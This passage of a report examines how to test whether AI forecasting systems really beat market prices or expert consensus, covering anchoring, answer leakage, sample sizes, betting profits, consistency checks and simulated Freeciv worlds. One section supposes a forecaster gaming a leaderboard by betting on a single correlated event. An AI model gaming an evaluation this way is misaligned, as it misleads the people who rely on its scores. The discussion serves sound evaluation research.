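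GPT-4.5 avoided most of that loss by changing the prices in its prompts very little, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, it repeated the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median change was half a percentage point. Staying this close to the price put it ahead of newer models on market questions. If the model had information that the price did not reflect, it would be hard to recover from half-point changes, because any weight large enough to make them matter would also magnify the rounding. The Institute points out that the model could have done better by looking up the current price instead of copying the older one.

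A strong system can use the market price to improve its forecasts without merely copying it. When Alur and colleagues gave the AIA Forecaster the price on the 76 ForecastBench market questions, its Brier score improved from 0.085 to 0.075, compared with 0.096 for the price itself. The same underlying model without search improved from 0.116 to 0.103 but remained worse than the price. Independent evidence seems to explain why only the system with search beat the price. But the researchers do not report the score of a weighted average of the price and the 0.085 forecast, so it is unclear whether showing the system the price was better than combining the two afterwards.

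How the prompt presents the market price also matters. *Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 on 856 Kalshi markets about whether a company would use a particular word on its next earnings call. The model had recent news and the transcript of the previous call.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model without the price | 0.1991 |
| Model with the price as one more piece of information | 0.1674 |
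| Model told to start from the price and revise it | 0.1470 |
| Market price alone | 0.1402 |
| 70% market price, 30% revised forecast | 0.1392 |

Telling the model to treat the price as a starting point removed most of the harm it did. The revised forecasts were also more useful when the price was near 50%. When the model and the market favoured different outcomes, the model was closer in 22 of 38 cases with a price between 50% and 70%, but in only one of 14 with a higher price.

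Still, the final mix improved on the market by less than 1%, and Kim and colleagues give no confidence interval. They also did not try mixing the price with the forecast the model made without seeing it. The formulas above imply that this mix would have beaten theirs if the independent forecast's best weight was more than about 0.11. An independent forecast can be far less accurate than the price, as this one was, and still improve the mix more than a forecast made after seeing the price.

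Anchoring a model to expert forecasts can make its own forecasts less accurate even as they look more professional. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (October 2026), Wang, Ji and colleagues had 13 open models predict companies' next quarterly earnings from their financial reports. The models either stated a figure directly or could state only an adjustment to the analysts' average forecast. Anchoring them to that average raised the share of forecasts inside the analysts' range from 41.1% to 59.5%, but it also increased the average error.

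The increase in error was 10.8, apparently in dollars per share, although the prompt limited adjustments to $3. An increase that large is possible only if the analysts' average was very far from the reported earnings in some cases, perhaps because of extreme or mismatched data. The anchored forecasts beat the median analyst about as often as the direct ones did, so typical accuracy may have changed little. The direct forecasts weren't fully independent of the analysts, because those prompts also included a summary of the analysts' forecasts. The study by Wang and colleagues therefore provides evidence against forcing a model to answer as an adjustment to the consensus, but it doesn't cleanly test the effect of hiding the consensus.

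### Own forecast first, consensus second

It is safest to save the model's own forecast, made with market prices blocked from its searches, before showing the model the consensus. The saved forecast can then be combined with the consensus, using a weight based on how earlier disagreements between the two turned out.

The second step is still useful because a model that learns its forecast is far from the market price may go back and find a mistake, such as a misread settlement rule. Cassi's system on ForecastBench works roughly this way. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) reports that the system finishes its forecast, compares it with the market price and, if the two differ greatly, has a language model review and adjust the forecast. A version with this review scored nearly 0.01 better than one without it. That is a large gain, but any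 move towards the price would probably have produced some of it, and the paper does not compare the review with giving the price a fixed weight.

Developers should be able to compare these methods if they save the model's first forecast. Once enough questions have resolved, they can score the first forecast, the revised one and a weighted combination of the first forecast and the consensus, and use whichever does best. Saved first forecasts would also help address Good Judgment's complaint that nobody has explored whether the leading systems forecast independently or just rework market prices.

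Until a new model has such a record, a user can keep the consensus, as the competence gate does for its first 150 questions, or give the model a small weight. A plain average is riskier. It worked for GPT-4 with the Metaculus crowd's median, but in ForecastGym it would have been less accurate than the market price alone.

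## How can a claim to beat the consensus be verified?

A claim to beat the consensus is easiest to verify on questions that resolve within weeks or months. A sound test has five steps:

1. Researchers choose the questions and the scoring rule before anyone knows the outcomes.
2. The model forecasts every question and marks those on which it expects to beat the consensus. The researchers save its answers with a time stamp.
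3. They record the consensus at the same moment.
4. When a question resolves, they subtract the model's squared error from the consensus's. If this paired difference is positive, the model did better.
5. They compare the average paired difference on the marked questions with the average on the rest.

Only the last step tests comparative self-assessment. A model that was slightly better than the consensus everywhere would still beat it on average on the marked questions, even if the model had marked them at random.

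Scoring both forecasters on the same questions makes the test much more sensitive, because luck affects both scores in similar ways. Suppose the consensus forecast is 10%, the model's forecast is 20% and the true chance is 20%. Across such questions, the squared error has a standard deviation of 0.32 for the consensus and 0.24 for the model, but the difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of only 0.08. If the two had answered separate sets of questions, the standard deviation of the difference would be 0.40, and the test would need 25 times as many questions to be equally precise.

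The age of the market price used for comparison matters because prices become more accurate as news arrives. On ForecastBench, a model that copied the current price would seem to beat a ten-day-old price by about 0.0076, three times the competence gate's gain in its main test. Tiwari and colleagues therefore used the latest price recorded at or before the forecast time and never filled gaps with later data.

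### Leaked answers

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so many tests use questions whose outcomes are already known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes several ways the answers can leak into such a test.

The choice of questions can reveal their answers. Suppose a dataset contains only questions that had resolved by January 2024, and one asks whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. That question could have resolved so early only if the answer was yes. *Pitfalls* found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' 2024 dataset were of this kind, and at least 10% in another dataset. The original human forecasters did not have this clue. If they gave the events a 30% chance, a model gave them 99%, and such questions made up 3.8% of the dataset, the model's average score would improve relative to the crowd's by about 0.019, more than seven times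 the competence gate's gain. Researchers can prevent this by using only questions that could have resolved either way by the date of the test.

Search engines can also leak later information, even when researchers restrict results by date. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. Another search returned a page dated January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. One remedy is to save part of the web in advance. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes a benchmark from the forecasting company FutureSearch in which agents research 1,907 resolved questions using a frozen snapshot of the internet. This prevents them from looking up the answers, but a model may still have learned some of them in training.

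A model's stated training cutoff is only a rough guide to what its training data covers. GPT-4o normally answered as if its data ended in October 2023. When a prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between Biden and Xi to 15 November. The date may have been a guess, because in October the press was already discussing a visit. *Pitfalls* recommends leaving a few months between the stated cutoff and the first test question, or using only events after the model's release.

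In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) measured how much leakage might distort a comparison. Ten large commercial models and five small ones forecast questions from the play-money market Manifold without searching the web. On the initial 208 questions, the small models' average forecast had a Brier score 35.8% worse than the large models'. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, it was only 8.9% worse. The small models' score barely changed (from 0.345 to 0.340), while the large models' score worsened from 0.254 to 0.312. The 94 questions were therefore probably not much harder, and the large models had probably seen some of the answers to the initial questions. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, although with so few questions some of that drop could be luck.

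Douven also compared each model with the market price at the model's own training cutoff, so that neither had later news. The models' Brier scores were still 1.61 to 2.64 times the market's. This comparison used all 208 questions, so the models did worse despite any leaks. But for markets that opened after the cutoff, Douven had to use the opening price, which may have favoured the market.

Resolved questions are still useful for developing a system. FutureSearch used them for most of the work on its agent, but it treats live tournaments run by others as the authoritative test, according to its *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026). A claim to beat the consensus should also be tested in such tournaments.

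### How many questions does a test need?

The number depends on the size of the advantage and on how much the paired difference varies:

questions needed = (2.8 × standard deviation of the paired difference / average advantage)²

With this many independent questions, a real advantage of the given size has an 80% chance of producing a 95% interval that excludes zero.

In Tiwari and colleagues' main test, the average gain was 0.0025 and the paired difference had a standard deviation of 0.0384. These figures give their estimate that confirming a gain of that size takes about 1,800 independent events. Their held-out test had 947 events, and its interval crossed zero. With that many events, the interval would have had only about a 50% chance of excluding zero if the true gain were 0.0025. Confirming the slightly smaller gain found in the held-out test would take about 2,250 events.

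The number of events needed to verify an advantage over the consensus falls quickly as the advantage grows. Suppose the true chance of each event is 50%, the model's forecast is 50%, and the consensus is wrong by a fixed amount.

| Error in the consensus | Average advantage | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 0.0025 | about 3,100 |
| 10 percentage points | 0.01 | about 780 |
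| 20 percentage points | 0.04 | about 200 |

A model that marks a few hundred questions on which the consensus is badly wrong is much easier to check than one that is slightly better on everything. Showing that the model can identify where its advantage is larger takes more data than showing that it has an advantage. If it marks half of the questions, showing that its advantage is larger on those than on the rest by a given amount takes four times as many questions as showing an average advantage of that size.

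These numbers are counts of independent events. Ten questions about one election may all depend on the same swing in the vote, so together they may provide little more evidence than one question. Tiwari and colleagues therefore grouped questions about the same event or data series, which reduced their 1,173 held-out questions to 947 events.

The Brier score also makes some advantages harder to see. *Pitfalls* gives an example with 50 questions that are coin flips and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who gives the right base rates scores about 0.149. Perfect foresight on the rare events would lower this to 0.125, while a moderate improvement on the coin flips, from 0.25 to 0.15, would lower it to about 0.10. Rare events therefore have to be scored separately to test whether a model is better at them. The settlements also have to be reliable. If 2% of them are wrong, events with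 a true chance of 1% will be recorded as happening about 3% of the time, and a model that predicts 3% will score better than a market that correctly predicts 1%.

### False winners

Suppose researchers compare ten models with the market in five subjects, and no model has any real advantage. That makes 50 comparisons, each with a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the model's favour. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be about 72%.

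A false winner can also appear to have a large advantage. If each subject has 30 questions and the paired difference has a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of the 50 results will typically show a gain of about 0.04, even though the true gain is zero. Someone who searched such results for subjects where a model "knows best" would almost always find one that seems to qualify.

Researchers can limit false positives by requiring stronger evidence from each comparison. Dividing the usual 5% threshold by 50 keeps the chance of any false positive across 50 comparisons to about 5%, but each comparison then needs a little more than twice as many questions to detect the same advantage. After a correction for multiple tests, Dominus found that none of 527 ForecastBench entries beat the market. Researchers can also pick the model and subject with the best result on one set of questions, then test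 only that pair on new ones. Having the model mark in advance the questions on which it should beat the consensus offers similar protection, as long as the researchers report every set it marked.

Shared causes also create false winners, because a forecaster can top a leaderboard by gambling on one event that affects many questions. Suppose an election is a toss-up, and each of 100 other events has an 80% chance if one party wins and a 20% chance if the other does. An honest forecaster says 50% for each event and scores 0.25. A gambler who assumes the first party will win says 80% for each, which scores 0.16 if the guess is right and 0.52 if it is wrong. The gambler's expected score is 0.34, much worse than the honest forecaster's, but the gambler beats the honest forecaster half the time. With many gamblers in a contest, the leader is likely to be one who guessed right. *Pitfalls* says it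 is unclear whether current models behave this way. It recommends several test periods with different forecast dates, so that no single event decides all of them.

### What a profit proves

Betting makes a model quantify its disagreement with the market. A profit does not prove that the model was right to disagree, because profits can have other causes, as Gu and colleagues show. One of the five authors works for the research arm of Kalshi, which charges fees on trades.

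Their paper pairs each proper scoring rule with a way of betting. For the Brier rule, the bettor buys 2(p − q) contracts on each outcome, where p is the forecast and q the price, and sells if the number is negative. The expected profit is then

expected profit = accuracy gap + squared distance between p and q − trading costs

The accuracy gap is the market's expected Brier score minus the bettor's. A bettor who is more accurate than the market therefore makes money if trading costs are low enough. Gu and colleagues prove that this is essentially the only kind of strategy that guarantees a profit to every forecaster who beats the market on the chosen score.

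Because of the second term, a bettor who is less accurate than the market can also profit. In the earlier example, the market gives two outcomes 50% each, the bettor gives them 90% and 10%, and the true chances are 60% and 40%. The bettor buys 0.8 contracts on the first outcome and sells 0.8 on the second. Each position earns 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 on average, for a total of 0.16 before costs.

The accuracy gap is negative. Adding up both outcomes, the bettor's squared distance from the truth is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 and the market's is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, so the gap is −0.16. The squared distance between the bettor and the market is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, and −0.16 + 0.32 = 0.16. (Like Brier's original formula, these figures count both outcomes, which doubles them.)

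The profit depends on being able to buy everything at the opening price. Some markets instead use an automated market maker, a program that raises the price as people buy. If the program used the Brier rule, the price of the first contract would rise steadily from 50 to 90 cents as the bettor bought, averaging 70 cents. The contract is worth 60 cents, so the bettor would lose 0.08 on it and another 0.08 on the second contract. The total loss of 0.16 equals the accuracy gap because the rising price cancels the squared-distance term. Researchers who want profits to measure accuracy could therefore have models trade against such a program.

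Otherwise, they can take the profit, before costs, of anyone who bets by this rule and subtract the squared distance. The result is the difference in Brier scores, because the equation holds for every actual outcome as well as on average. Saving the forecasts and prices and comparing the scores directly is simpler.

A betting loss does not prove worse judgment either. Gu and colleagues describe an event with three outcomes that the market prices at 80%, 10% and 10%, while the true chances are 10%, 10% and 80%. A forecaster who says 64%, 32% and 4% is slightly closer to the truth than the market. But if this forecaster bets by the Kelly criterion, a rule that here divides the money in proportion to the forecast, they lose 28 cents per dollar on average.

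The same thing happens with real models. Gu and colleagues simulated bets for 18 entries at real buying and selling prices, but ignored any effect of the bets on those prices. The table splits some of the returns under the Brier rule into the two parts. A letter after a model's name marks the prompt version.

| Entry | From accuracy | From distance | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9% |
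| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | +64.8 | −0.2% |

Ten of the 18 entries made money, but five of those were less accurate than the market. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5 (B)'s return was 2.3% to 33.3%, so its profit is unlikely to be luck. Even for Gemini 3.1 Pro, most of the return came from distance.

Gu and colleagues also had Gemini 3 trade on Kalshi with real money for 26 days. It turned $200 into $360.67, an 80% return, filling 236 orders in 129 markets and paying $26.31 in fees. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24.2%, so a few trades produced most of the gain. The researchers present the pilot as a test of whether the strategy could work under real trading conditions, and it did. The pilot is weak evidence of better judgment because it was short and involved only one trader. The agent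 also kept adjusting its positions as prices moved, so it could have profited by predicting price changes without knowing more about the events themselves.

The Brier rule sets stakes from the forecast and the price alone, so the stakes don't show which disagreements with the consensus the model trusts most. Researchers could instead give the model a fixed budget, let it choose its own stakes, and compare its profit with what the rule would have earned on the same budget. If the model earned more than the rule over many independent events, that would be evidence that it knew which of its disagreements deserved more trust.

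### Checking answers against each other

Many important questions will not resolve for decades, and some never will. One way to test forecasts on such questions is to check whether they are consistent with each other.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed checking whether a model's answers are consistent with each other when people can't reliably judge whether they are correct. They found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. They also found that GPT-4 forecast that a sports record would get worse and then better, though a record can only stay the same or improve.

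*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) measures a model's inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it. Suppose exactly one of two parties will win an election and a model gives each a 60% chance. A trader could sell the model a contract on each party for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out only $1. Paleka and colleagues found that forecasters with more consistent answers also tended to have better Brier scores once the questions resolved.

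An inconsistency proves that a forecaster is making an avoidable error. If a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election, the average squared error is 0.26 whichever party wins, while giving each 50% would score 0.25. If two market prices had this inconsistency, a model that changed both to 50% would be certain to beat the market by 0.01, and researchers could verify its claim before the election. The gain is certain because the model makes the smallest correction that removes the inconsistency. Forecasts of 90% and 10% are also consistent, but they would beat the market only if the favoured party won.

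Consistency proves much less, since a forecaster can be perfectly consistent by giving 50% for every two-party election. The correlation with Brier scores might also disappear if developers trained models to pass the checks, because a simple program can make probabilities add up to 100% without making them more accurate. Failing a check is therefore a good reason to doubt a model's claim to beat the consensus, but passing adds only a little support.

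### Replaying a simulated world

No market can directly settle a causal question, which is about what difference an action would make. Alexander gives the example of whether a Democratic victory would harm the economy. Traders could bet on how the economy will do if the Democrats win, but the Democrats might win because the economy is already bad, and it might then stay bad. Only one of the two results will happen, so nobody can observe the difference between them.

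The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem with Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. In the first version of the test, published in June, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) copies a saved game, changes one thing in one copy and lets both copies continue under computer players. The change either switches one civilisation's government to a republic or adds 500 gold to its treasury. A forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and predicts what will happen with and without the change.

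A November version of *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) replays each simulated world 1,000 times from the same point. It uses the share of replays in which an event happens as the event's true probability, with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. This removes most of the luck that forces real-world tests to use so many questions. If the consensus says 10%, the model says 20% and the event happens in 190 of 1,000 replays, the model was clearly closer on that question. Researchers would still need many questions to tell whether the model regularly beats the consensus.

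The 24 models in the November test were poor at forecasting Freeciv games. On 750 questions with true chances between 5% and 95%, the best model's average squared distance from the true probability was 0.103. Forecasting from how often similar events happened in the other games, which the models had not seen, gave a smaller error of 0.074. On another set of questions, the researchers told the models one true fact about the future and let them revise their forecasts. When the fact should have changed the forecast by more than five percentage points, the models moved in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often moved too far or not far enough, and on average the revisions did not improve their forecasts.

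For causal questions, the November test had models predict how many people in a simulated epidemic would catch the disease after a vaccination campaign. All 23 models with complete answers beat a baseline forecast that ignored the vaccine. Without a vaccine, only seven of the 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations. The researchers used the lowest reasoning setting available for each model, so these results probably understate what the models can do.

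The simulations have not yet tested whether models can beat a human consensus. In a June pilot, ten people answered 24 Freeciv questions, and their average forecast was about as good as giving every possible answer equal probability. With a stronger human crowd, researchers could ask models to mark the causal questions where they expect to beat it, then check nearly all the marks at once.

A good result in a game would still be only indirect evidence about real policies. *CivWorldBench* (2026), another benchmark built on Freeciv, warns that performance on it "does not validate policy recommendations for human societies". Lee, Merrill and Karger note that the computer players follow fixed rules and don't adapt as people do. Alexander is somewhat more hopeful that the gap in difficulty between ordinary and causal questions will be similar in games and in the real world, which would make games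 useful for measuring it.

Some evidence suggests that results on one forecasting test carry over to others. Models' scores in the November test correlated at 0.90 with their scores on Metaculus's FutureEval and at 0.86 with those on Prophet Arena, a benchmark of prediction-market questions. These correlations may largely reflect general ability, since both intervals included zero after the researchers accounted for it. A specific weakness also carried over. When models forecast Freeciv quantities 150 turns ahead, the result exceeded their 75th percentile 55.8% of the time, when it should have done so at most 25% of the time. The researchers found the same failure in forecasts of historical US measles data.

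### Answers that are more popular than people expect

When no outcome or simulation is available, the human crowd itself can sometimes yield a better answer. *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed asking people both what they think the answer is and how they think others will answer. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if most people chose a different one.

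Suppose researchers ask whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It is not, but 65% of people say yes, and on average people predict that 75% will. "No" gets 35% of the votes, more than the 25% people expected, so the method correctly selects "no". People who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others will get it wrong, while those who believe it is Philadelphia expect almost everyone to agree.

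Suppose 95% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65% say yes given that it is not. People who are unsure whether it is the capital will predict a share between 65% and 95%. The actual share is 65%, so "yes" is less popular than predicted. The argument holds as long as each answer would get more votes if it were true than if it were false.

In an earlier paper, *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), Prelec used the same idea to reward individuals. Part of each person's payment is ln(actual share / predicted share) for the answer they gave. In the Philadelphia example, people who said no would earn ln(0.35/0.25) = 0.34, and those who said yes would lose 0.14. Under Prelec's assumptions, each person maximizes their expected payment by answering honestly if everyone else does.

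A model's claim to beat the consensus becomes more plausible if the model disagrees with the majority but agrees with the surprisingly popular answer. The method cannot confirm the claim, because it relies on assumptions about how people form their predictions. It can also fail when nobody in the crowd knows the truth, which may be when a model has the most to add. Replacing the people with many copies of one model would not help, since the copies would probably share the same misconceptions and could all be rewarded for repeating the same wrong answer.

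### When does a track record carry over?

Trusting a model on a question that will not resolve means relying partly on its record on questions that did. That record is most useful when the model, its search tools and the kind of consensus are the same, and the new question resembles the old ones in subject, form and time horizon.

Existing track records cover a narrow range of questions. A table in the original ForecastBench paper, which *Pitfalls* reproduces, lists 6,402 questions from an earlier version of the benchmark. Of these, 3,353 were about security and defence, and nearly all of those came from one database of armed conflicts. Skill at predicting whether violence will increase in a region next month may not extend to predicting whether a peace treaty will last 20 years. Performance can also drop when the form of the question changes. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research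 Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

Researchers can test whether a model's record on some kinds of question predicts its record on others by leaving out one kind at a time. They could learn where the model beats the consensus in economics, sports and science, use that to predict where it will do so in politics, and then repeat this with each of the other subjects left out. They can test time horizons the same way, by checking whether results on one-month questions predict results on one-year questions. If the predictions are accurate each time, it is reasonable to apply them a little beyond the tested range, for example to two-year questions. If they fail from one subject to another even when the questions resolve, there is little reason to rely on them for questions without a resolution.

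For a long-range claim, the model can also predict earlier events that should happen if it is right and the consensus is wrong. Suppose a model forecasts that a technology will be widespread by 2040 and an expert panel disagrees. Both could forecast next year's prices, sales and number of working installations. If the model did better on many such forecasts, that would support its account of how the technology is developing but not settle who is right about 2040, because both could be wrong about what happens later.
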